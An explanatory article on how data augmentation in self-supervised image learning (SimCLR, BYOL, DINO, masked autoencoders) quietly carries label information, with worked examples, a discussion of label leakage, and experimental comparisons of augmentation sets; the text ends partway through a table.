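# Data augmentation as hidden supervision: how label information enters training on unlabelled images

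## What is data augmentation, and how do models train on it without labels?

Data augmentation makes new training examples by randomly altering existing ones. The usual alterations, or *augmentations*, for images are cropping out a part and enlarging it, flipping left to right, shifting the colours and blurring. In supervised learning, where every training image has a label, the altered copy keeps the original's label. For example, a photograph labelled "cat" is still labelled "cat" after a random crop and a flip, even though its pixels are now quite different. After training on enough of these copies, the network gives much the same answer wherever the cat is in the frame and whichever way it faces. A network is *invariant* to a transformation if it gives (nearly) the same output before and after the transformation.

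Somebody has to decide which alterations are safe, based on what the pictures show. Uelwer, Robine and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* that a car is still a car after a horizontal flip, while a vertical flip can put the sky at the bottom of the picture.

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. Uelwer and colleagues describe it as inventing a target for each image and then using ordinary supervised training to predict that target. Augmentation is an easy way to invent one. A program makes two altered copies of an unlabelled photograph. Each copy is a *view*, and two views of the same image form a *positive pair*. Training then adjusts the network until the two views give similar outputs. The procedure supplies no label, only the fact that both views came from one photograph. Someone still has to decide which alterations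 are safe, and the result depends on that decision far more than it does when labels are available.

### One training step in SimCLR

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced SimCLR, probably the easiest of these methods to follow, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). They trained it mainly on ImageNet, a collection of more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes such as "sea snake", "sandwich" and "leopard". Crowd workers supplied most of the labels, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016), but SimCLR does not use them during this stage of training.

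A SimCLR training step starts with a random batch of N images. It applies two random augmentations separately to each image, giving 2N views. Each augmentation takes a random crop, resizes it to the original size (with a random flip), randomly distorts the colours, and then applies a random blur. From a photograph of a dog, one view might show the head with a greenish tint and the other a blurred hind leg in grey.

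Next the *encoder*, written f, turns each view into a vector h of 2,048 numbers. The encoder is a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, and h is the *representation*, the thing the whole exercise is for. A much smaller network, the *projection head* g, then maps h to a vector z of 128 numbers, and the loss works on z. For a positive pair of views i and j it is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

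In this formula, sim is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature τ is a positive constant, and a smaller τ makes differences in similarity count more. The sum runs over every view in the batch except i itself. This includes the partner j and the 2(N − 1) views of the other images, which serve as *negatives*. With 8,192 images, the largest batch that Chen and colleagues tried, each positive pair has 16,382 negatives.

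The fraction is the probability of picking j, out of all the other views, as the one from the same image. The loss is small when this probability is close to 1. SimCLR averages the loss over all positive pairs, taking each in both orders, and changes the weights of f and g slightly to lower it. It then repeats the process on the next batch with new random views.

Most people call this loss *InfoNCE*, a name van den Oord, Li and Vinyals gave to a slightly more general form in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Chen and colleagues called their version NT-Xent. *Contrastive learning* is training that pulls positive pairs together and pushes views of different images apart.

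For example, suppose the batch holds two photographs, one of a cat and one of a truck, so there are four views. Let i be the first cat view and τ be 0.5. Suppose i has similarity 0.8 with the other cat view, 0.2 with one truck view and −0.1 with the other. Dividing by τ gives 1.6, 0.4 and −0.2. The exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 0.82, which add up to 7.26. The probability of picking the right partner is 4.95/7.26, or 0.68, and the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 0.38. If the other cat view had similarity 0.2 and the first truck view had 0.8, the probability would fall to 0.21 and the loss would rise to 1.58.

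With τ = 0.1, the same two cases give losses of about 0.003 and 6.0, so at a low temperature a mistake contributes far more to the loss than a pair that is already right. Chen and colleagues tried four temperatures from 0.05 to 1 and got their best representations at 0.1.

The negatives in the toy batch all show a different kind of thing, but in a real batch some belong to the same class as the image they are compared with. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images contains about four photographs of each. Because the loss doesn't use labels, it pushes a cat's views away from those of other cats just as it does from those of trucks.

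van den Oord and colleagues also worked out which score would make the loss as small as possible. For a reference view c and a candidate view x it is proportional to p(x | c)/p(x): how likely x is as the partner of c, divided by how likely x is in general. A real network only approximates this, but the formula makes plain where the augmentations come in. They fix how often any two views turn up as partners, and so they fix the score that training aims at.

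### Testing the representation

After training, Chen and colleagues discarded the projection head and kept the encoder. The encoder's output h performed better than the head's output z by more than ten percentage points, even though the loss had acted on z. Their explanation is that training makes z invariant to the augmentations, which removes information that h still holds. To check, they added random rotations to the augmentations, then trained a small network to predict which of four angles had been used. It was right 67.6% of the time from h and 25.6% from z, where guessing gives 25%.

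"Better" here means more accurate on a *linear probe*. The researcher freezes the encoder, runs labelled images through it, and trains a linear classifier on the resulting representations. For each class, the classifier computes one weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers in a representation, then picks the class with the largest sum. It can do little to reorganise the representations, so its accuracy on held-back images shows how well the encoder had already separated the classes. The labels train only the classifier. The usual probe uses ImageNet's own labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition, running since 2010, that made ImageNet a common benchmark. On the ImageNet probe, SimCLR's ResNet-50 reached 69.3% accuracy, and a version four times as wide reached 76.5%, the same as an ordinary ResNet-50 trained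 with all the labels.

A *downstream task* is any labelled task on which someone later tests or uses a representation, and the ImageNet probe is one of many. A linear probe can also miss information that the representation contains. van den Oord and colleagues trained a model on speech and probed its frozen vectors for phones, the basic sounds. A linear classifier got 64.6% right and a classifier with one hidden layer got 72.5%, so a good part of the information was present in a form that a linear probe could not use. The main alternative to probing is *fine-tuning*, in which training on the labels also changes the encoder's weights.

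### Collapse

Contrastive learning needs negatives to prevent *collapse*, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector. If the loss only rewarded agreement between positive pairs, a collapsed encoder would minimise it despite being useless. The InfoNCE loss penalises collapse. If all vectors are identical, every similarity is 1, so the probability in the cat-and-truck example is one in three and the loss is log 3 = 1.10, compared with 0.38 for a network that tells the two photographs apart.

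Training with negatives requires very large batches or a stored bank of old vectors, however, and several methods do without them. A *joint-embedding method* is any method that trains the representations of two views to agree, with or without negatives.

*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) presented BYOL, which uses two copies of a network. The online copy has a small extra network, the predictor, and learns to predict the target copy's output for the other view. The target copy is not trained directly; its weights are a slow-moving average of the online copy's. Grill and colleagues acknowledge that a constant output would still solve this problem, but their training runs never ended there, and they conjecture that such solutions are unstable. DINO, presented in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021),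 also trains a student network to match a slow-moving teacher, with outputs in the form of probabilities. It subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs so that no single output dominates, then sharpens them so that they do not all become equal. Each operation prevents the collapse that the other would cause alone. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) prevents collapse most directly. It keeps the term that pulls two views together and adds a penalty whenever the spread of any output across the batch drops below a threshold. A further penalty applies when two outputs vary together, since outputs that all carry the same information are a subtler form of collapse.

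VICReg avoids collapse by construction, but Bardes and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was no clear account of why BYOL and its relatives avoid it.

### Masked image modelling

Another way to create a target is *masked image modelling*, which hides part of the image and trains a network to fill it in. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder (MAE), which cuts the image into square patches and removes 75% of them at random. The encoder processes only the remaining patches. A small second network, the decoder, then predicts the pixels of the missing patches, and the loss is the squared error on those pixels. The share removed has to be high because neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the network could fill in a few gaps just by extending lines and textures. After training, the decoder is discarded, like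 SimCLR's projection head.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict features of the hidden region instead of its pixels. *Human-JEPA* (2026) says they are appealing because they avoid both contrastive learning's dependence on augmented positive pairs and pixel prediction's tendency to focus on low-level detail.

MAE has no positive pair in its loss, and He and colleagues found that it works with little or no augmentation, which raises the question of whether hand-designed augmentations are still necessary. They also found that enlarging the decoder from one block of layers to eight barely changed accuracy after fine-tuning (84.8% to 84.9%) but raised linear-probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%. The result of a comparison between MAE and a joint-embedding method can therefore depend on which of these accuracies a paper reports.

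### From agreement to SimCLR, and the methods of 2026

Learning from agreement is much older than SimCLR. In *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, Karakasis and Saad (2026) trace it to the statistician Harold Hotelling. In 1936, he took two sets of measurements, such as reading and arithmetic scores, and looked for the combination within each set that made the two combinations correlate most strongly.

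*A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (Becker and Hinton, 1992) trained neural networks using agreement instead of an external teacher that specifies the right output. Small modules received separate but related parts of the input, such as adjacent patches of an image, and learned by making their outputs agree. Becker and Hinton reasoned that neighbouring patches have common causes in the world. A network with no prior knowledge of a third dimension learned in this way to extract depth from stereo images made of random dots.

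In *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dosovitskiy, Fischer and colleagues (2014) made related inputs by taking small patches from unlabelled images and altering each one many times by shifting, scaling, rotating and recolouring it. They treated each patch and its altered copies as one class, then trained a network as an ordinary classifier on up to 16,000 of these surrogate classes. They noted that the method assumes the alterations do not change what the image shows. For example, a network that has learned to ignore colour cannot do well at telling black panthers from pumas.

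A classifier with one class per image becomes unwieldy as the number of images grows. InfoNCE avoids this by comparing each view with a sample of others. Chen and colleagues credit Becker and Hinton with the original idea and say that almost every component of SimCLR had appeared before. Their contribution was to define the task through augmentations alone, whereas earlier contrastive methods had built it into the network's architecture. They also showed how much the results depend on the choice of augmentations.

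*Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey, sorts current methods into contrastive, non-contrastive and masked modelling. Some methods combine these approaches, such as iBOT, which trains on both matching views and predicting masked patches. *CascadeJEPA* (2026) distinguishes methods that train for invariance, which typically need strong augmentation, from methods that train by prediction, which often need only light augmentation. *SiamJEPA* (2026) still treats collapse as a central challenge for joint-embedding methods, including JEPAs.

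Training with negatives has become less common. According to *You Don't Need Strong Assumptions* (2026), leading vision models such as DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 build on self-distillation, the student-and-teacher scheme of BYOL and DINO. Matching views has remained more common. The small version of DINOv3, for example, turns any image into 384 numbers, and Jensen (2026) notes in *Playing with Vision Embeddings* that its training makes different crops and augmentations of one image produce similar numbers.

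## In what sense do augmentations carry label information?

SimCLR trains without labels, but each of its positive pairs relies on a judgement about labels. Its designers included random recolouring because they judged that recolouring a photograph does not change what it shows. This means that the two views belong to the same class, and the designers could judge this without knowing whether any particular photograph showed a dog or a truck. *Label information* is anything that narrows down which labelling of the data is correct. A true judgement of this kind is label information because it rules out every labelling that puts the two views in different classes.

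Abu-Mostafa (1992), in *A Method for Learning from Hints*, set out the idea for neural networks 28 years before SimCLR. Let f be the function to learn, such as the one that gives each image its class, and let g be the network's current guess at it. A *hint* is anything the researcher knows about f. Formally, it is a set of functions that includes f. An *invariance hint* is the knowledge that f(x) = f(x′) for certain pairs of inputs, such as an image and a shifted copy of it. The penalty on such a pair is

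$$(g(x) - g(x'))^2$$

while the penalty on an ordinary labelled example is $(g(x) - f(x))^2$. The correct answer f(x) appears only in the penalty for the labelled example. Abu-Mostafa nevertheless treated a set of labelled examples as one more hint, since it also shrinks the set of functions that f could be, and proposed training on batches from each hint in turn. Pairs alone are not enough, because a collapsed network pays no penalty on any of them.

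### Eight images and 256 labellings

For example, a dataset might contain eight images, each with one shape on a plain background. The shape is a circle or a square, red or blue, on the left or on the right, and each combination occurs once. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the images with two classes, A and B, so someone who knows nothing else about the labels has 8 *bits* of uncertainty (the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities).

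Suppose the training program recolours images at random. It can turn the red circle on the left into the blue circle on the left, so whoever runs it is committed to giving those two images the same label. This rules out half of the 256 labellings, leaving 128. There are four such pairs and each one halves the count, so 16 labellings (4 bits) remain. The true label of a single image would also have halved the count. By this measure, a positive pair gives exactly as much information as a label, as long as earlier pairs do not already imply that its two images share a label.

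Now suppose the program can also move the shape from one side to the other, but changes only one attribute at a time. The red circle on the left pairs with the blue circle on the left, which pairs with the blue circle on the right. The first and last of these must therefore share a label, although they never form a positive pair. Chains like this link all four circles into one group and all four squares into another. Only four labellings (2 bits) remain possible: everything is A, everything is B, circles are A and squares B, or the reverse. One labelled circle and one labelled square are enough to identify the correct one.

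If the program alters shape and position but leaves colour alone, it links the same eight images into a red group and a blue group. Four labellings again remain possible. Two of them give every image the same class, and only these two are also possible under the shape grouping.

| What the program alters | Groups | Labellings left | Bits left | Circle vs square still possible? | Red vs blue still possible? |
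|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 256 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | 4, by shape and position | 16 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Colour and position | 2, by shape | 4 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Shape and position | 2, by colour | 4 | 2 | No | Yes |
| All three | 1 | 2 | 1 | No | No |

The number of bits measures how many labellings the pairs rule out, whether or not the correct labelling is one of those ruled out. If the task is to separate red from blue, the first recoloured pair already rules out the correct labelling. If the network has become fully invariant to colour, training on labels later cannot recover it.

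Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues (2023), in *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning*, got a similar result with real images. They trained the same network with the same contrastive method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and changed only the augmentations. With padding, colour inversion, rotation and random cropping, ten clusters of the representations nearly matched the ten digits, with an adjusted mutual information of 0.83 (about 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match). With vertical flips, rotation, random cropping and random erasing, this score fell to 0.37, and the accuracy of a linear probe for digits fell from 99.6% to 62.1%. The clusters were still fairly well separated, but they now followed line thickness and the flow of the writing, an interpretation based on looking at the clusters rather than on a score.

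### Groups without names

Positive pairs determine which images belong in the same group, but not which label each group gets. In the example, swapping A and B everywhere satisfies every pair just as well.

Augmentations also leave open which groups to merge. Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) formalise this in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*. They treat augmentations as a rule that divides all inputs into groups of equivalents, and they consider every task whose labels are constant within each group. Suppose the groups are triangles, squares and circles. One task might be to name the shape and another to tell only whether it has corners. The groups are therefore usually finer than the classes of any one task, and a single grouping serves many tasks without indicating which one somebody will want. With recolouring alone, the 16 surviving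 labellings of the eight images include circle versus square, left versus right, and an odd one that puts left circles and right squares together.

The names have to come from labels, and chaining augmentations determines how far each label reaches. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, trained a classifier on a few labelled images while also training it to give the same prediction for an unlabelled image and its altered copy. They analysed this using a graph with an edge between two images whenever an augmentation can turn one into the other. Ordinary supervised augmentation carries a label only to an image's direct neighbours. In the example, a label on the red left circle would reach the blue left circle and the red right circle but not the blue right one. Training on the unlabelled images as well carries the label through the whole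 connected group, so a perfect classifier needs at least one label in every group.

Labels chosen at random are less efficient, since several may land in the same group. Xie and colleagues give the chance that a new image falls in a group without a label as

$$\sum_i P_i (1 - P_i)^m$$

where m is the number of labels and $P_i$ is the probability that a random image belongs to group i. Four random labels on the eight images, with repeats allowed, miss the relevant group about 59% of the time if there are eight groups, 32% if there are four and 6% if there are two. Dubois and colleagues reach the same expression for equal groups from a different direction, as the worst expected error of an ideal representation. They conclude that augmentations should be as strong as possible while still preserving labels.

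### Where real training departs from the example

The eight-image example is simplified in that its pairs act as strict rules, its groups are complete, and no pair joins two classes.

In real training, the loss falls as the outputs for the two views become more similar, but nothing forces them to be equal. SimCLR's encoder, for instance, kept information about rotations even after training with them. A network can also make the outputs similar without learning everything the views have in common. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested this in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, using synthetic video frames that show a digit moving over a background photograph. They controlled which of three factors the two views shared: the digit, its position or the background. When the views shared only the digit, a linear probe made 16.8% errors on digits and 88.6% on backgrounds, where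 guessing among ten classes gives 90%. When they shared only the background, the digit error was 88.6% and the background error 51.7%. When they shared all three, the digit error was still 88.8%. The two views in each pair showed the same digit, but the network could match them by their backgrounds and learned almost nothing about digits.

The groups are also incomplete. Xie and colleagues assume that every altered image could itself occur in the data, that alterations never change the label and that any alteration can be undone, though they call these assumptions simplistic. No crop or colour shift turns a photograph of one cat into a photograph of another, so strictly speaking every photograph would be its own group. The pairs would link the views of each photograph but would not show which photographs belong together. Links between photographs come from views that look alike, such as close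 crops of the fur of two grey cats. Theorists describe how strongly views are connected with an *augmentation graph*, which has weighted edges. Whether two similar crops get similar outputs also depends on the network. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* shows that guarantees based only on the augmentations and the value of the loss are vacuous in some settings.

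Finally, some pairs join two classes. Lee, Hwang and Shin (2020), in *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations*, give the example of rotation, which turns a 6 into a 9. They trained linear classifiers on raw pixels to separate the two digits. The error was 0.2% for upright digits and 13% once the data included copies rotated by quarter turns under their original labels. Rotation also makes birds and bats harder to tell apart, because bats usually hang upside down. Chaining spreads the effect of such mistakes across both classes. In the eight-image example, a single pair that joins a circle to a square merges the two groups, leaving only the two labellings that put everything in one class. A wrong label on one circle would have affected only the circles.

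It might seem that the contrastive loss itself favours the real classes, so that the choice of augmentations matters less. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared a standard contrastive loss with a version that uses labels to remove images of the same class from the negatives. Both versions take their positive pairs from augmentation. For N images with at most n in any class, they proved that

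$$0 \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{without labels}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{with labels}} \le \log\left(1 + \frac{n e^2}{N - n}\right)$$

When there are many classes, few of the negatives belong to the image's own class, so removing them changes little. The bound is about 0.6 with 10 equal-sized classes and under 0.01 with 1,000.

The bound depends only on the sizes of the classes, so it would also hold if the ImageNet photographs were assigned at random to 1,000 classes. The closeness of the two losses therefore cannot explain why cats end up near other cats rather than near the other images in a random class. That must come from the positive pairs, the photographs and the network. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) gives augmentations a more direct role. It starts from supervised learning, written as matching each image to a prototype of its class,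 and approximates this with unlabelled images and augmentations, which yields a loss close to InfoNCE.

### A prior that matches the labels, or the labels themselves

Augmentations can carry label information that nobody took from labels. *Hints* (1995), a review of Abu-Mostafa's approach, defines hints as properties of the target function that people know independently of the training examples. If someone recolours the eight images because they expect shape to matter and colour not to, they are using a *prior*, an assumption made before looking at the labels, which may or may not match them.

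Suppose instead that someone has all eight labels and tries every combination of alterations. Each of the three attributes is either altered or left alone, so there are eight combinations. They train a network with each one, measure its accuracy with a linear probe and keep the best. The training runs still use no labels, but the person uses the labels to choose among them. This is *label leakage*. It can produce the same augmentations as the prior, so nobody can tell from the finished program which of the two was used.

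With other labels, the two people could have made different choices. If the correct classes had been red and blue, the person with the labels would have altered shape, but the person with the prior would still have recoloured the images, which would have been wrong.

In the example, choosing among eight combinations of alterations can bring at most 3 bits from the labels into training, yet altering colour and position removes 6 bits of uncertainty about the labelling. The rest comes from the menu of alterations, which assumes that the class ignores at least one whole attribute. This assumption fails for 218 of the 256 labellings, which depend on shape, colour and position together, so every alteration on the menu is wrong for them. Even someone who uses labels to choose alterations therefore relies on a prior about which ones to try.

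A good prior can give about the same accuracy as a search that uses labels. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to transform the colours of an image, then used one channel of the result as one view and the other two channels as the second view. They tested this on STL-10, which has 100,000 unlabelled and 5,000 labelled images. Contrastive learning reached 81.5% accuracy with views made from the original red, green and blue channels. It reached 86.0% when the labelled images helped to train the colour transformation, although the contrastive training itself used no labels. The standard colour space YDbDr, which separates brightness from colour, reached 86.6% with no learned transformation. YDbDr was designed to suit human vision, without access to STL-10's labels, but its split also suited the classes.

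Labels can enter still more directly, by determining which images are paired. In *Fuzzy Overclustering*, Schmarje, Santarossa and colleagues (2021) sorted images of plankton, some with labels and many without. They paired each unlabelled image with an altered copy of itself, and each labelled image with a different image of the same class, which stands in for an ideal transformation. If the labels are right, these same-class pairs are complete and pure, since they can join two organisms that no crop or rotation would connect. They serve the same purpose in training as augmented pairs, but all of their information about the classes comes from annotators.

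Leakage matters when counting how many labels a method needs. A method that uses 50,000 labelled images to choose its augmentations and another 1,000 to train a probe has used 51,000 labels, even if its pretraining used none. Leakage also matters for new tasks, because an augmentation tuned to one set of labels may not suit another, and accuracy on the first set doesn't show whether it will.

### Who calls this supervision

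Several groups separately came to see the choice of augmentations as a form of supervision. In the impact statement of their 2020 paper, Tian and colleagues warned that views made without labels are not free of bias, since one colour space may hide information that another reveals. They wrote that the choice of views plays "a similar role to the choice of training data and training annotations". *Active Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) argues that the main limitation of self-supervised learning is its need for samples that somebody already knows to be semantically alike. Bendidi and colleagues call the design of transformations a form of supervision, which they say may be unconscious.

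Lao (2026) gives the fullest statement in *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning), arguing that training without labels can still involve human supervision. Human judgement enters through data collection and the training objective. Contrastive learning, for example, assumes that two views of an image show the same thing and that different images show different things. This suits pictures with one main object but makes less sense for a crowded scene or a microscope slide. Flipping an image from left to right is harmless for most objects but can reverse the meaning of a road sign.

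Lao also counted how often the word appears in paper titles at the three leading computer vision conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, from 2013 to 2025. At CVPR the share of titles with "unsupervised" peaked at nearly 4% in 2021 and fell to about 1% by 2025, and "self-supervised" also declined after a peak around 2021. A language model scanned the full text of 17,435 CVPR papers for work on unsupervised or self-supervised learning. The share of papers with such work rose from 10.13% in 2015 to 22.17% in 2021 and fell back to 12.85% in 2025. Lao read the 287 CVPR papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title and found that a growing share rely on a model somebody else had pretrained. A few model families, including DINO, account for much of this.

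These counts show that the vocabulary changed and that many "unsupervised" methods inherit choices made elsewhere. They do not show that anyone was misled, and they measure nothing about augmentations. Lao calls them descriptive and offers possible explanations. For example, authors may now consider pretraining too ordinary to mention in a title, and methods with weaker assumptions may compare poorly with large pretrained models.

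Lao's remedy is a short disclosure checklist for papers that claim to learn without labels:

| Item | What the paper should state |
|---|---|
| Dependence on pretraining | Whether the method uses a pretrained model, which one, and roughly how much compute it took |
| Frozen or adapted | Whether the pretrained parts stay fixed or train further, and which layers |
| Scope of pretraining data | Size and type of data, public or private, and overlap with the later task |
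| Priors in the data | Sources, filtering rules, and any bias towards single objects, viewpoints or scenes |
| Learned invariances | Augmentations used, invariances they enforce, and known failures |
| Leakage from evaluation | Whether anyone tuned settings or representations on the evaluation data |

The two disclosures that bear most directly on augmentations match the two routes in the eight-image example. A paper discloses its prior by listing its invariances, and discloses a leak by reporting any tuning on evaluation data. If it listed the augmentations without the tuning history, readers would not be able to tell the two apart.

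### Is the disagreement about a word?

One objection is that all learning needs assumptions. Someone always chooses the sensors, data, preprocessing and objective, and if each of those choices counts as supervision, every method is supervised and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Lao raises this objection and agrees that learning without assumptions is neither possible nor desirable. Lao replies that unavoidable assumptions are all the more worth stating, because a reader who does not know them cannot tell why a method works or where it will fail.

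Lao answers three further objections. The first is that web photographs do tend to show centred objects, so methods should exploit this. Lao agrees, but argues that researchers should state the assumption. The second is that only performance matters, to which Lao replies that a strong result may not carry over to another kind of image. The third is that a focus on assumptions would fragment the field. Lao expects it to help, since researchers could judge each method against others with similar assumptions.

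This is a good argument for disclosure, but it does not show that "supervision" is the right word for what authors should disclose. A checklist of "assumptions" would cover the same six things. Existing classifications don't settle the question either. Lao classifies self-supervised learning as unsupervised, while *Augmentations vs Algorithms* (2024) calls it a type of supervised learning in which the model generates weak labels from its own input. Both describe the same procedure, and no experiment could show that either classification is wrong, so this part of the dispute is about wording.

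Abu-Mostafa's definition even supports the objector, since it counts both labelled examples and invariances as hints and does not distinguish between them. But hints differ in what they rule out. A general preference for simple functions, for example, does not favour circle versus square over red versus blue on the eight images, because the two labellings are equally simple. Random recolouring keeps the shape labelling and excludes the colour one. An assumption that picks out particular labellings in this way replaces some of the annotators' work, which a general preference for simplicity does not. The distinction is blurry in practice, because a real network may learn colour more easily than shape, or the reverse.

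Other parts of the dispute are factual, whatever terms people use. A person can look at road signs and check whether flipping preserves their meaning. Whether a research team chose its crop size by looking at accuracy on labelled images is also a matter of fact, and two methods that both report "no labels in pretraining" can differ on it.

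## What does a model learn when the augmentations change?

Researchers study the effect of augmentations by changing only them and keeping the images, network, loss and length of training fixed. Most evaluate the trained network with a linear probe. A few examine the network's filters or compare whole representations.

### Crops and the colour shortcut

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in 2020, using SimCLR on ImageNet. They tested cropping, rotation, cutout (blanking out a patch), colour distortion, blur and Sobel filtering (which keeps mainly edges), individually and in pairs. SimCLR always crops and resizes ImageNet photographs because they come in many sizes, which makes it hard to test other alterations on their own. The team therefore cropped each image once, then applied the alterations under test to only one of the two views. This lowers accuracy, but they did not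 expect it to change how the alterations compare.

No single augmentation produced a good representation, even though the network could match two views of the same image almost perfectly. Combining two augmentations made the matching harder and the representations much better. Random cropping with random colour distortion stood out among the pairs.

Chen and colleagues argue that crops alone leave a shortcut. Most patches of a photograph have a similar mix of colours. Crops of a dog on a lawn are mostly green and brown, and crops of a ship at sea are mostly blue and grey. They plotted histograms of pixel intensities for several crops of two images, and these alone were enough to tell the images apart. A network can therefore match views by their colours without learning anything about dogs or ships. Colour distortion makes the histograms of the two views differ, so the network has to find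 something else they share.

Although colour distortion makes colour unreliable for matching views, the network still represents it. SimCLR turns one view in five grey, and Chen and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a view was grey or coloured. Always answering "coloured" would be right 80% of the time. The small network was right 99.3% of the time when given the representation h, and 97.4% of the time when given the projection head's output z.

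*Augmentations vs Algorithms* (2024) helps show how much the shortcut matters outside SimCLR, because it trained six self-supervised methods with the same five sets of augmentations. Besides the methods already discussed, these included SwAV, which assigns views to learned clusters, and two versions of MoCo, a contrastive method that, like BYOL, uses a slow-moving copy of the network. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. "Multi-crop" adds further crops of each image as extra views.

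| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo v2 | SwAV | DINO | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop only | 43.6 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 21.4 | 49.8 | 65.1 |
| Crop and colour | 65.4 | 69.6 | 69.2 | 67.2 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| SimCLR's set | 68.7 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 74.2 |
| BYOL's set | 69.5 | 74.2 | 72.5 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 77.4 |
| Multi-crop | 71.2 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 75.9 |

Adding colour distortion to crops raised SimCLR by 22 points and SwAV by 46, but BYOL by only 4. The shortcut therefore depends on the method as well as on the images. SimCLR and SwAV are the only two of the six without a slow-moving copy of the network, which may explain why they do so much worse without colour distortion, though the methods differ in other ways too. The best and worst methods are 44 points apart with crops alone and 7 points apart with multi-crop. Of the gain from SimCLR to DINO, the paper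 credits about 5 points to augmentations, 2.3 to larger models and 2.1 to changes in the algorithm. All these figures come from ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, and the differences shrink on much larger datasets, according to *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024).

The finding that no single augmentation suffices is also specific to photographs. *Self-supervised Radio Representation Learning* (2025) trained an encoder on raw radio signals with one augmentation at a time, froze it, and trained a final layer to estimate the angle at which a signal arrives. The mean error was 30.43 with no augmentation. Randomly dropping antennas alone reduced it to 8.94, and setting parts of the signal to zero alone reduced it to 7.43.

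### Why stronger colour distortion helps SimCLR but not supervised training

Chen and colleagues then varied the strength of the colour distortion. At strength 1, the program can multiply an image's contrast by 0.2 to 1.8, and at strength 1/8 by only 0.9 to 1.1. The ranges for brightness, saturation and hue also scale with strength. The team trained one ResNet-50 with SimCLR for 100 epochs (passes over ImageNet) and another with labels for 90 epochs, using the same alterations.

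| Augmentation, besides cropping | SimCLR, linear probe (%) | Supervised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, strength 1/8 | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| Colour, strength 1/4 | 61.0 | 76.7 |
| Colour, strength 1/2 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Colour, strength 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| Colour, strength 1, with blur | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| AutoAugment | 61.1 | 77.1 |

The opposite trends in the two columns matter more than the scores themselves, which date from 2020 and come from short training runs. Later methods score far higher.

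A network trained with labels has to predict the class, and colour is sometimes good evidence of it. A lemon and a lime, for example, differ in little else. Random recolouring weakens that evidence and gives the network more varied images to fit in the same time. It brings little benefit, because a colour histogram that only identifies one photograph doesn't help predict the class of new ones. SimCLR's loss, by contrast, rewards any feature that identifies the photograph, whether or not it relates to the class. Recolouring still weakens the evidence that separates lemons from limes, but it also removes the cue the network would otherwise rely on most to match two views of the same photograph. On ImageNet, the benefit of removing that cue outweighs the harm from weakening the class evidence.

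The fall in the supervised column is partly due to short training. When Chen and colleagues trained the supervised ResNet-50 for 500 epochs, the order reversed, with accuracies of 76.2% with crops, 76.5% with colour added and 76.7% with blur as well. At 1,000 epochs there was no clear trend, with accuracies of 75.8%, 75.2% and 76.4%. So the strength of the colour distortion makes little lasting difference to supervised training, while in SimCLR the same range of settings changes accuracy by almost five points.

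The last row of the table, AutoAugment, shows something similar. An automatic search found this set of alterations by using labels to train supervised models. AutoAugment gave the best supervised result but did worse in SimCLR than plain colour distortion at half strength. A set of augmentations can fit the classes well and still let the model learn a shortcut.

Unwanted noise affects training much as unwanted colour does. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) compared supervised and self-supervised training on corrupted images, and the self-supervised methods lost much more accuracy. They did better when the augmentations resembled the corruption. A supervised network can learn from the labels that the noise is unrelated to the class, but a self-supervised network can learn this only if the noise differs between the two views.

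### When views share several things at once

The colour shortcut is a conjecture about photographs, where nobody controls everything that two crops have in common. Tian and colleagues controlled exactly what two views shared in an experiment with moving digits. One view in each pair was a run of ten video frames. The other was a single image based on a later frame, with the chosen factors kept and the rest drawn at random. After contrastive training, they ran a separate linear probe for each of three tasks. When the views shared a digit, its position and a background, the network learned almost nothing about digits.

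| What the two views share | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
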